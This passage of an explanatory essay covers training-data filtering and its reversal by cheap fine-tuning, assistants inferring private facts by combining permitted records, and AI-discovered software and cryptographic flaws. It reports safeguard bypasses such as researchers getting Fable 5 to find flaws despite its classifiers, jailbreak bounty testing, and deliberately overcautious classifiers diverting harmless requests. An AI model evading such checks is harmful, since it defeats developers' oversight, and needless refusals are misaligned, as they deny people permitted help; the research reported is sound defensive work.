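Developers have also filtered the training data of specialised scientific models. Evo 2 learns from DNA sequences much as a language model learns from text. Its training data contained 9 trillion DNA base pairs, the letters of the genetic code, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says the developers left out pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. ScienceBlog reports that when the developers tested the model on certain tasks involving the missing viruses, it did no better than chance.

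Later tests were less reassuring. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 before and after fine-tuning on the kind of data its developers had withheld. It found signs that the exclusion was a weak safeguard, although the model's abilities in this area remained modest. Another group also improved some of the withheld abilities by fine-tuning. But no unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so neither test could show how much ability the exclusion had removed or how much fine-tuning restored.

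Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, solved this problem by training both kinds of model themselves. They trained versions of ESM-2, an older design that learns from proteins, with and without viral proteins in the data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter made the models worse on viral proteins and barely affected their main abilities elsewhere. The damage also grew with model size. On one type of prediction for viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from growing larger as the unfiltered models did, compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

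Fine-tuning on the removed data restored nearly all the lost performance, and cost less than $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so the researchers think it could become an obstacle for much larger models. They conclude that, at present, developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed for retraining. Controlling the data is difficult for proteins because most of the relevant data is already public.

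These tests measure how well a model predicts biological data, not its ability to cause harm. The researchers know of no benchmark that translates one into the other for this kind of model.

### One fact or a whole subject

The results on Paris and on hazardous biology are compatible. GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on thousands of distances and had already learned where the world's cities are. Deleting one city's name left both the clues and the knowledge needed to interpret them. *Deep Ignorance* removed much of the background knowledge along with the individual facts, so its models had less from which to infer what was missing. A model trained on no other geography would presumably have learned the distances to City 50337 but been unable to identify the city.

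Such a model would also be useless for planning a trip. Removing a subject protects its facts by making the model worse at everything that depends on them, and this most harms people with good reasons to ask. That may be acceptable for a narrow subject that few people need, but it would be much harder to justify for all of medicine, which Rathi and Radford chose only as a convenient test.

Removing more data doesn't always add much protection. Maiwald and colleagues compared a filter that removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans with one that removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. In a model with 650 million parameters, the wider filter removed 42 times as many entries but increased the damage by a factor of only about 1.6.

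Removing a subject also does not always remove every clue to it. The same researchers fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This closed 63% of the original gap with the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins on one set of tests, and 33% on another. The unfiltered model also improved and stayed ahead, so the filter still made a difference. By contrast, the models were poor at predicting the sequences of viral families they had not seen, even when they had learned from other families. How much a model can learn about a removed subject from a neighbouring one therefore depends on which ability a developer is trying to prevent.

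Removing a single fact is less likely to work. A developer would have to find every document that contributes to the inference, including those that mention something as innocuous as a distance to Sydney. Cutting one sentence often failed in Rollings and Oard's redaction tests, and those involved only ten paragraphs at a time, while training data can contain hundreds of billions of tokens.

### What remains untested in the strongest models

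The largest language model in these filtering experiments has 6.9 billion parameters and performed worse than the best models of its time. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered hazardous text, but none had published precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the filters work in the models people are most worried about.

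The evidence so far is mixed on whether removing data works better or worse as models grow. Filtering hurt larger models more on the removed subject, and retraining the larger protein models cost more. But GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at connecting scattered facts. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could eventually reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses or from a few examples in a prompt. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

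The tests of filtered models mostly measured how well the models predicted text or answered short questions. None gave a model with expert knowledge of the neighbouring subjects a long time to work out what was missing. The Paris experiment also prevented the models from writing out their reasoning, so it doesn't show what they could have inferred with more effort.

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if strong models can work out a removed subject. A model that has to reason through the subject step by step writes much more than one that answers from memory, which gives monitoring software more to detect. This depends on the model drawing its conclusions in writing, but GPT-3.5 appears to have identified Paris during training, before anyone had asked it a question.

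## Assistants that combine records they are allowed to read

An AI assistant in an office gets most of its information about the company after training, by searching the company's files when someone asks a question. The usual safeguard is a permission check. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a common design in which each document is labeled with who may read it, and software removes the documents a user may not read before any text reaches the model. This stops the model from quoting a forbidden file, but the software checks each document separately, so it does not account for what several permitted documents reveal together.

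Suppose a manager named Dan may read his team's calendars, leave requests and expense claims, and asks the assistant who could lead a new project. The records on one team member, Priya, contain these items:

- Her calendar has a private appointment every third Tuesday.
- Her leave requests cover the two days after each of those Tuesdays and give no reason.
- One of her expense claims, for a Tuesday taxi to a client, starts from a street beside a hospital.

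The assistant replies that Priya is probably having chemotherapy, which patients often receive in three-week cycles, and suggests someone else for the project. Dan had permission to read all three records, so the software did not block the request. No record states a diagnosis, so nobody could have restricted access to it. Dan could have noticed the pattern himself, but he would have had to look for it by comparing records from three systems. The assistant may also be wrong. Priya may be taking her father to the hospital, in which case she could lose the project because of an illness she doesn't have.

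Companies want assistants that can combine documents like this. *ENTLORE* (2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about an organisation. Some of the questions are about relationships that no document states, and a system scores points for working them out.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004) helps explain what is wrong with the assistant's answer. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists five things that describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and on what terms it is shared.

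Priya gave Dan her leave dates so that he could plan around her absences. The assistant's answer is still about Priya and still goes to Dan, but it turns her leave dates into health information for a decision about her next job. A permission check covers the recipient and the document but usually not the purpose, and it can't cover a type of information that appears only in the answer.

People's reactions to such inferences also depend on who uses them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from their own chat histories. Participants were more curious than distressed. They generally accepted the chatbot's company making and using such inferences, but were much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps using them.

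Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues based ConfAIde, an early privacy test for language models, on Nissenbaum's theory. In its hardest part, people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, before the colleague joins. The model then writes a summary for everyone or a to-do list for the colleague. GPT-4 revealed the secret 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57%, although the researchers had told both to protect privacy. The transcripts stated each secret outright, so the test measured whether models withhold a secret they have read, not whether they reveal one by combining records.

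### Tests with memory and office data

Newer tests give models much more information. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models about 147 remembered details for each of ten fictional people and had them write to recipients such as landlords and loan officers. A detail counted as leaked if the model ever revealed it to someone who shouldn't have it. GPT-5 had leaked 0.1% of the details after one task and 9.6% after 40. Running each task five times raised the figure to 25.1%. Other models ranged from 14.8% to 69.1%.

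Small risks grow quickly with use. If a model has a chance p of revealing a detail in any one answer, and the answers are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 1% chance per answer, the model has a 33% chance of revealing the detail within 40 answers.

Training can raise or lower these rates. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports a method that kept a small model's leak rate on this test below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% without the method. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that, after extra training to be helpful, brought up inheritance disputes in visa applications.

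*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulated office tasks in which an agent searched emails, chats and calendars. Each task typically involved four facts that the recipient needed and four that the agent should withhold. The nine models disclosed at least one sensitive fact in between 16% and 51% of tasks, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 leaked least but passed on only 53% of the needed facts, while Grok-3 leaked most and passed on 95%. GPT-5 passed on almost as many needed facts as Grok-3 (93%) but leaked in only 28% of tasks.

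In all these tests, some record states the fact the model should withhold. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests aggregation, using 288 fictional histories that link a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date only when several conversations are combined. In one history, a conversation explains that "Wickerway Circuit" is a repayment schedule for rent arrears, and others connect the user to it and give the next payment date. The assistant's task is only to write to a letting desk about changing a payment date.

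The researchers tried six memory systems with the same 9-billion-parameter model. The model stated the whole sensitive link in at least two of three attempts in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the system, and in 22.9% of cases when its prompt contained the full conversations.

They then replaced the names and identifiers that connected one record to another. When the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosures fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. A scan for sensitive words would have found the same words before and after the replacement, so it would have missed the connections that made the records revealing. The largest model in the study had 31 billion parameters, and the rates may be quite different for leading assistants.

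Research on this problem is still uncommon. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that inference, aggregation and leaks by agents together received less than 8% of the attention. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that many security tests can't detect leaks between conversations because they reset the agent after each task.

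### Secrets that no answer states

A model's answers can reveal a fact without mentioning it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) told models to keep a word secret while writing a story. A second model was given two stories and tried to pick the one that went with the word. It often succeeded because the first models noticeably avoided the secret. Short pieces such as jokes did not reveal the word.

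*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect with secret numbers. The researchers put a number in the context (the text a model receives with a request) of eight commercial models, and all eight refused to reveal it. They then trained a separate program to recover the number from statistical patterns in the models' ordinary answers. The program recovered two-digit numbers every time from the two most affected models, and most four-digit numbers from one of them. It recovered no information about numbers of four digits or more from two other models.

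A model told to protect a number can reveal it, probably because the model avoids the number, which is then absent where it should sometimes appear by chance. With some models, a more emphatic instruction made the number easier to recover.

A similar program could sometimes tell whether a model's memory included a particular fact about its user, such as a health condition, but it was much less reliable, and the researchers tested it on only one fictional user. To recover a number, an attacker must also know its length and be able to practice on the same model or a similar one. This method is therefore a greater risk to short codes than to Priya's illness, which an assistant is more likely to reveal by mentioning it.

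### Giving the assistant only what a task needs

To help Dan choose a project leader, the assistant needs to know who is available and who has the right skills, but it doesn't need taxi receipts. Task-limited access would withhold the receipts even though Dan is allowed to read them. *Beyond Document Retrieval* recommends separate checks on the person a question concerns, the business area and the individual fields in a record. Software outside the model should enforce these checks, so that nothing the model writes can widen its access.

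This works only if someone knows in advance which facts a task requires. That is easy for booking a meeting room but hard for a question like "How is the team doing?" The necessary facts may also be revealing, as when Priya's availability alone shows that she is absent every three weeks.

*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) measured the downsides of dividing up the data. It tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 265 workplace scenarios. In one of three designs, a single agent had everyone's records. In the other two, each employee had an agent with only that employee's records, and the agents had to ask each other for the rest. The table averages the results over the eight models. A leak counts if it occurred in any of three runs.

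| Design | Inappropriate facts leaked | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with all records | 36.8% | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Separate agents, through a coordinator | 26.4% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Separate agents, talking directly | 19.0% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Dividing the records roughly halved the leaks at best, and the agents then missed much of the information they needed. By design, an agent could complete every task without leaking anything, so the leaks were due to the models' poor judgement. In a closer look at one model, personal facts unrelated to the task leaked only 0.2% of the time, but private details attached to a needed fact leaked 35.7% of the time. For example, a colleague may need to know that someone is busy at ten o'clock, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

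Giving each of that model's agents a private memory, plus one they all shared, raised the proportion of restricted facts that reached the wrong employee's agent from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on the privacy instructions.

Yang and colleagues found that stricter limits can prevent aggregation almost entirely. When they gave the model only the first record that its memory system retrieved, it never disclosed the whole link. But with one memory system, its task completion rate fell from 20% to 13%. Masking personal details also stopped the disclosures, but cut the rate to 5%.

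### Checking what an answer implies

An output-side control could check each answer before anyone receives it. The check has to cover what the answer implies as well as what it states. ConfAIde included a simple version, in which a second model received only the answer and tried to name the person behind the secret.

Such a checker needs information about which facts to protect and what the recipient already knows. A stranger learns little from "Priya is away every third week", but a colleague who once saw her at the hospital may be able to work out why. The checker also has to be about as good at drawing inferences as the recipient, or it will approve answers that let the recipient infer protected facts.

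In the tests with memory, filters, which were separate models that could edit or block answers, prevented far more disclosures than instructions did. Telling the model to be careful about combining records reduced disclosures only from 13.9% to 13.2% with one memory system and from 11.1% to 5.9% with another. Filters reduced them to zero and 0.3%, respectively, with no clear gain or loss on tasks that depended on content. However, Yang and colleagues had told the filter what each task permitted, which a real office would have to work out for itself.

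The filters in the workplace scenarios had a clearer drawback. Gupta and colleagues report that the better of the two reduced leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of needed facts gathered also fell, from 97% to 78%. Filters that check only the text would also miss the statistical leaks that Fairoze and colleagues found, since the secret number doesn't have to appear in any answer.

### Tracking what a recipient has learned

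Answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Dan might ask on Monday about Priya's availability and on Thursday about her travel expenses. A check that considers each answer separately could allow both. A system that tracks what each recipient has learned could refuse the second request.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested this idea with several agents that each held a different table. In one scenario, one table linked customer numbers to names, another linked customers to purchases, and a third linked products to health conditions in insurance claims. Together, the tables suggested that a man with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring his heart at home. An attacking model questioned the agents in turn, following a correct plan from the researchers. Other scenarios combined tables for harmless purposes, so agents that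 refused everything would also score badly.

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmful inferences the agents blocked, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests that succeeded.

| What the agents had to go on | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own tables only | 31 / 69 | 34 / 66 | 71 / 64 |
| Also a list of sensitive combinations and past questions | 30 / 64 | 39 / 74 | 92 / 64 |
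| Also an estimate of what the questioner knew | 89 / 57 | 97 / 53 | 94 / 62 |
| The list, all agents' histories and a vote | 87 / 70 | 90 / 70 | 88 / 66 |

A record of past questions hardly helped the two weaker models until the researchers had them estimate what the questioner could now work out. GPT-5 used the record well without that step. Pooling the agents' histories let more harmless requests through than adding the estimate did, even though any single agent could veto an answer.

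Tracking requires more information than the other controls. The system needs a record of every answer a person has received from any assistant, what they have learned elsewhere, and which combinations are dangerous. Patil and colleagues supplied the list of dangerous combinations, but nobody in Dan's office would have thought to list the combination of Tuesdays, leave and a taxi receipt. The system would also need a rule for whether two managers who talk to each other count as one recipient. The Census Bureau could add up privacy losses across its tables because the noise put a known limit on the loss from each release, but an ordinary sentence about Priya has no such limit.

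The tracking record would itself be sensitive, since it would list what each employee knows about the others. Refusals can also reveal information. If the assistant describes everyone's availability except Priya's, Dan learns that it is hiding something about her. To prevent this, the assistant would have to refuse the same question about everyone, including people who are only on holiday.

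## Software flaws and cryptographic weaknesses found from public material

Priya's employer could have protected her by keeping one of three records from Dan. A flaw in open-source software can't be hidden this way, because the code is public so that people can run it, check it and build on it, and anyone who reads it closely enough can find the flaw. Mathematics is even harder to withhold. A court could order *The Progressive* not to print Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, but a weakness in a published encryption method follows from the method itself, so someone in any country could work it out even if nobody had written it down.

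Personal data differs from mathematics because someone has to record it first. If nobody had kept the taxi receipt, Dan's assistant would have had less to combine. Dalenius's test doesn't help with mathematics, because the ideal reasoner it assumes would already know every consequence of what has been published. The only protection is the work it takes to find a weakness, and AI models are reducing that work.

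People can repair flaws, unlike diagnoses, so a flaw mainly needs to stay secret until programmers have corrected the code and users have installed the update.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

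Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps including some less careful ones, to reach this level soon, and it wanted defenders to start first. Under Project Glasswing it shared the model with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and Anthropic announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

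Restricting the model's release, a capability-side control, does not make the flaws harder to find for anyone with a comparable tool. Data filtering would be a poor substitute. Anthropic attributes the model's skill with flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so a model too weak in those areas to find them would also be of little use to programmers.

Anthropic also limited what it published. For many unrepaired flaws, it released only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details. Nobody can practically recover the details from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes them after a repair, anyone can check that they match it.

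### How large was the lead?

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compiles the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview deserved this treatment. It distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. On an index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

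In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at one of these simulations, and no other model had succeeded.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and Epoch AI could not tell how many of these flaws an earlier model would have found with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. The model's practical advantage in searching may have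 been that it generally raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, which saves human reviewers time.

Epoch AI still concluded that if such a model were widely available, defenders would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. That conclusion supports restricting access temporarily, mainly because of what the model could do with a flaw after someone had found it.

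### Sending requests to a weaker model

Two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Separate classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user is told about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted partners could use Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted.

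For the public, Anthropic had replaced a limit on access with a control on the model's outputs. The classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short trial.

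Anthropic had deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, which burdened people with harmless questions. At first, the classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. The company also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

Within three days of the arrangement's start, Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the safeguards, and on 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off both models for everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests.

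During the dispute, Anthropic tested weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Opus 4.8. The result helped Anthropic's case for lifting the controls, but it also shows a limit of routing flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Routing can protect only against the misuse of flaws that Fable 5 could find or exploit and Opus 4.8 could not.

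Other companies' models also narrow the gap. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Anthropic moved to three tiers of vetted access in October.

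### Weaknesses in the mathematics

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced a more serious kind of discovery (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately" found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

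It is easy to confuse this announcement with two sets of results that Anthropic had already published.

| Announced | What the findings concern | What became public |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July, by Anthropic | HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and a simplified version of the common cipher AES | A detailed account |
| 30 November, by Anthropic | Some systems based on lattices, a leading foundation of post-quantum cryptography | The mathematical results |
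| 5 December, by Anthropic and OpenAI | Some of the cryptography now protecting the internet | That weaknesses exist, but no algorithm, method or exact date of discovery |

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the July findings affected no system in use. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser judges that the lattice attack would need a quantum computer and astronomical resources to threaten today's systems. Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) and the two companies describe the undisclosed weaknesses as separate from the lattice work. Anthropic therefore published the findings that posed a remote risk but withheld details of the weaknesses in cryptography that was in use.

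The companies told the US government before telling the public and consulted it on what to disclose. On 2 December the NSA (2026) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat but that researchers expected attacks to improve.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that in talks going back to the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration reportedly asked them to stop this work, partly for fear that China might steal it.

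VandeHei was unsure whether all three complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who say that they did, and that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October and Google's has nearly stopped since November. The joint statement does not mention a pause.

According to the same sources, the NSA is considering requiring that it see significant code-breaking results first and that people in the AI industry hold security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. Seeing results first would give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it breaks codes and can benefit from weaknesses that nobody repairs. In this case, though, it warned the public sooner than the companies had expected.

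Anthropic and OpenAI promised to restrict access to their findings, tighten security around their strongest models, and add safeguards so that their models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not give enough detail for outsiders to judge these measures. The safeguards may also hinder defenders, since cryptographers learn whether a system is sound by trying to break it.

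### Time to repair

The companies argue that restricting access gives defenders time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that there was only a "limited window" to strengthen defences. How useful that time is depends on how long repairs take and how many others are looking for the same flaws.

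Suppose each outside group that searches for a particular weakness has a chance q of finding it in any month, independently of the others. With k groups, the chance that none of them has found it after t months is

(1 − q)^(kt)

The table uses an invented value of 5% for q.

| Time needed for repair | Still undiscovered, one group searching | Still undiscovered, five groups searching |
|---|---|---|
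| 1 month | 95% | 77% |
| 12 months | 54% | 5% |

On these numbers, secrecy works well for a program that its maintainers can patch in a month, but badly for a weakness that takes a year to remove when several groups are searching for it. Cryptography is closer to the second case, because an algorithm can be built into many products that different organisations have to replace. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they are now aiming for the first half of 2027. Organisations with fewer engineers will presumably take longer.

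Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, accepts careful disclosure when people need time to make repairs. She objects to slowing the research itself, because no one can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within national borders or "a handful of AI laboratories". The security expert Christopher Soghoian makes the same point in the Geo News report: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to make these decisions about encryption.

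Much of this disagreement comes from treating withholding a finding and stopping the search as the same thing. Withholding a finding gives defenders time to repair a weakness they know about, while pausing the search leaves them unaware of weaknesses that a foreign laboratory may find anyway. The best argument for a pause is that producing a result creates much of the danger if rivals are more likely to steal it than to reach it themselves. But a pause would mostly give up the defenders' lead if rivals would soon reach the result on their own.

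### How often do others find the same flaw?

The missing evidence is how often a second group independently finds the same flaw, and how much later. Two teams could estimate how often this happens by searching the same program separately and comparing lists. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists, the second team has rediscovered half of the first team's flaws, and the program probably contains about 100 (40 × 50 / 20). If only two appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 1,000. Any particular undisclosed flaw would then be fairly unlikely to be rediscovered, but keeping it secret would protect users less, because an attacker could find a different one. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is usually higher.

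The evidence is mixed. The OpenBSD flaw apparently went unnoticed for 27 years, although someone may have found it and kept quiet, and earlier reviewers did not have today's models. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code. Weaker models also reproduced the results in Amazon's report, which is better evidence for Goldwasser's view, but Anthropic says finding those flaws required none of Mythos's special abilities.

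A more useful test would take models that other developers release three, six and twelve months later, give each one a complete program with no hints, and count how many of the withheld flaws it finds at a fixed cost. Anthropic's published fingerprints could help, because if an outsider reports one of those flaws before it is repaired, the dates will show how long the head start lasted.

The timing is harder to judge for cryptography. One of Reuters' sources mentions estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to this kind of mathematics, a rival could reach the December findings before even Anthropic and OpenAI finished replacing their own systems. But a model of equal general ability might never try the right approach, and outsiders don't know when the 90 days began because the companies have not said exactly when they made their discoveries.

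The joint announcement shows only that at least two laboratories, both American, can find weaknesses of this kind, and each may have found a different one. If they found the same weakness, that would be strong evidence that a third laboratory could find it too. The government received both companies' reports and could announce whether they overlap without naming an algorithm, although confirming an overlap would also encourage others to look.

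## Laws on bulk data and on inferred data

Governments can do little to stop a foreign laboratory from working out a mathematical result, but they can regulate who buys personal records and how companies use what they infer from those records. An American rule limits how much data can be transferred in dealings with hostile countries. European data protection law and California's privacy act instead give some protection to inferred facts.

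The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) describes the kind of case the American rule responds to. Journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points, covering millions of people, from a data broker, a company that trades in personal data. The points were tied to advertising IDs, the codes that let advertisers recognise a phone. The journalists used the points to build movement profiles of tens of thousands of national security and military officials. They could then work out these officials' names, homes, workplaces, family situations and hobbies.

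### The volume thresholds

The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025. It names six "countries of concern": China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Americans and American companies may not sell or license bulk sensitive data to those governments, to companies based there or at least half owned by parties there, or to foreigners who live there. They may still hire such people, take their investment or buy their services if they follow federal security requirements, which include masking or encrypting the data. This exception does not cover genetic and similar biological data.

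"Bulk" depends on the kind of data, as set out in the Department of Justice's *Data Security Program* (2025), its answers to common questions.

| Kind of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomes, whole or partial | 100 people |
| Three other kinds of large-scale biological data, such as surveys of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
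| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

If a file mixes several kinds of data, the lowest of their minimums applies. There is no minimum for location data from listed government sites or for data that the seller markets as being about government staff.

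That last exception depends on the seller's description, so it can miss people whom a buyer could pick out without it. In November 2024 the magazine WIRED used broker data to track up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. The military sites that the final rule added to the list are all in the United States and its territories, so a file on those devices alone would apparently be too small for the rule to cover unless the seller advertised whose they were.

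The Department of Justice chose the thresholds by order of magnitude and admitted that anything more precise would be speculative. It argued that a limit of one million for identifiers would let a hostile government buy the passport and Social Security numbers of everyone in San Francisco from one company and those of everyone in Detroit from another. It also worried about what a small sample reveals about a whole population. The thresholds do little to reduce that risk, because the rule lets a company sell the health data of several thousand people, and a random sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate most proportions to within about three percentage points.

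### Why anonymised and encrypted data counts

The rule applies whether or not the seller has anonymised or encrypted the data. The Department of Justice reasons that hostile governments hold large datasets and good tools for re-identifying people, so a weakly anonymised file is about as dangerous as one with names. It refused to exempt records de-identified to the HIPAA standard.

One commenter objected that the Department's studies did not show that anyone can re-identify truly anonymised data. The Department replied that the commenter had provided no contrary evidence. The HIPAA test that El Emam's group reviewed does provide some, but an intelligence service may have much more auxiliary information than those testers had, so the Department's caution is reasonable.

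Encrypted data gets the same treatment because encryption protects it only as well as the owner protects the key. The regulation, the Department of Justice's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* (2025), gives the example of a cloud company that stores encrypted genomic data for a clinic and hires technicians in a country of concern. The company breaks the rule even if the technicians can access the files only in encrypted form. With health or financial data, the company could hire them if it met the security requirements, which good encryption can help it do.

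### Fifty sellers and 99 genomes each

A buyer can get around a volume limit by splitting a purchase into smaller ones, and the rule deals with only some of the ways to do this. It adds up everything that passes between the same seller and buyer in 12 months, so a company that sells a Chinese laboratory 60 genomes in March and another 60 in September exceeds the limit. One commenter complained that two deals a month, each covering 450 people's financial data, would also exceed the limit within a year (2 × 12 × 450 = 10,800).

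The threshold applies separately to each seller's sales to a buyer. In an example from the Department of Justice, 50 sellers each supply the same buyer with 99 genomes, so the buyer gets 4,950 even though every sale is below the threshold. The Department used this example to argue against higher limits, since the same 50 sellers could supply 49,950 genomes under a threshold of 1,000. A lower threshold means a buyer needs more sellers to get the same number of genomes, but it doesn't stop the buyer from combining their data.

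The rule treats the linking of records similarly. If an American company sends a list of names to one firm and a list of device codes to a related firm, and both lists include employee numbers, the Department of Justice considers the names and codes linked. But if the buyer gets the names from an unaffiliated seller, the list of device codes does not become sensitive, even if the buyer can match the two. The rule also excludes data that is already lawfully public. It therefore disregards much of the other information the buyer has, although the buyer's ability to re-identify people was the reason for covering anonymised data.

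The rule also bans anyone, including foreigners, from making a transaction for the purpose of evading it. A buyer who spread purchases over 50 sellers to stay under the limit would probably violate this ban. But the evasion might go unnoticed, because each seller knows only about its own sale, and the main ban applies only to sellers who knew, or reasonably should have known, that they were breaking it. Crowell & Moring's *Ready to Know Your Data* adds that companies need not decrypt or aggregate the data they hold to comply.

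An American middleman is easier to stop. A broker in Ohio may collect the 4,950 genomes, because the rule generally doesn't cover sales between Americans, but may not sell the collection to China. If the broker sells it to a European company, the contract must forbid resale to a country of concern.

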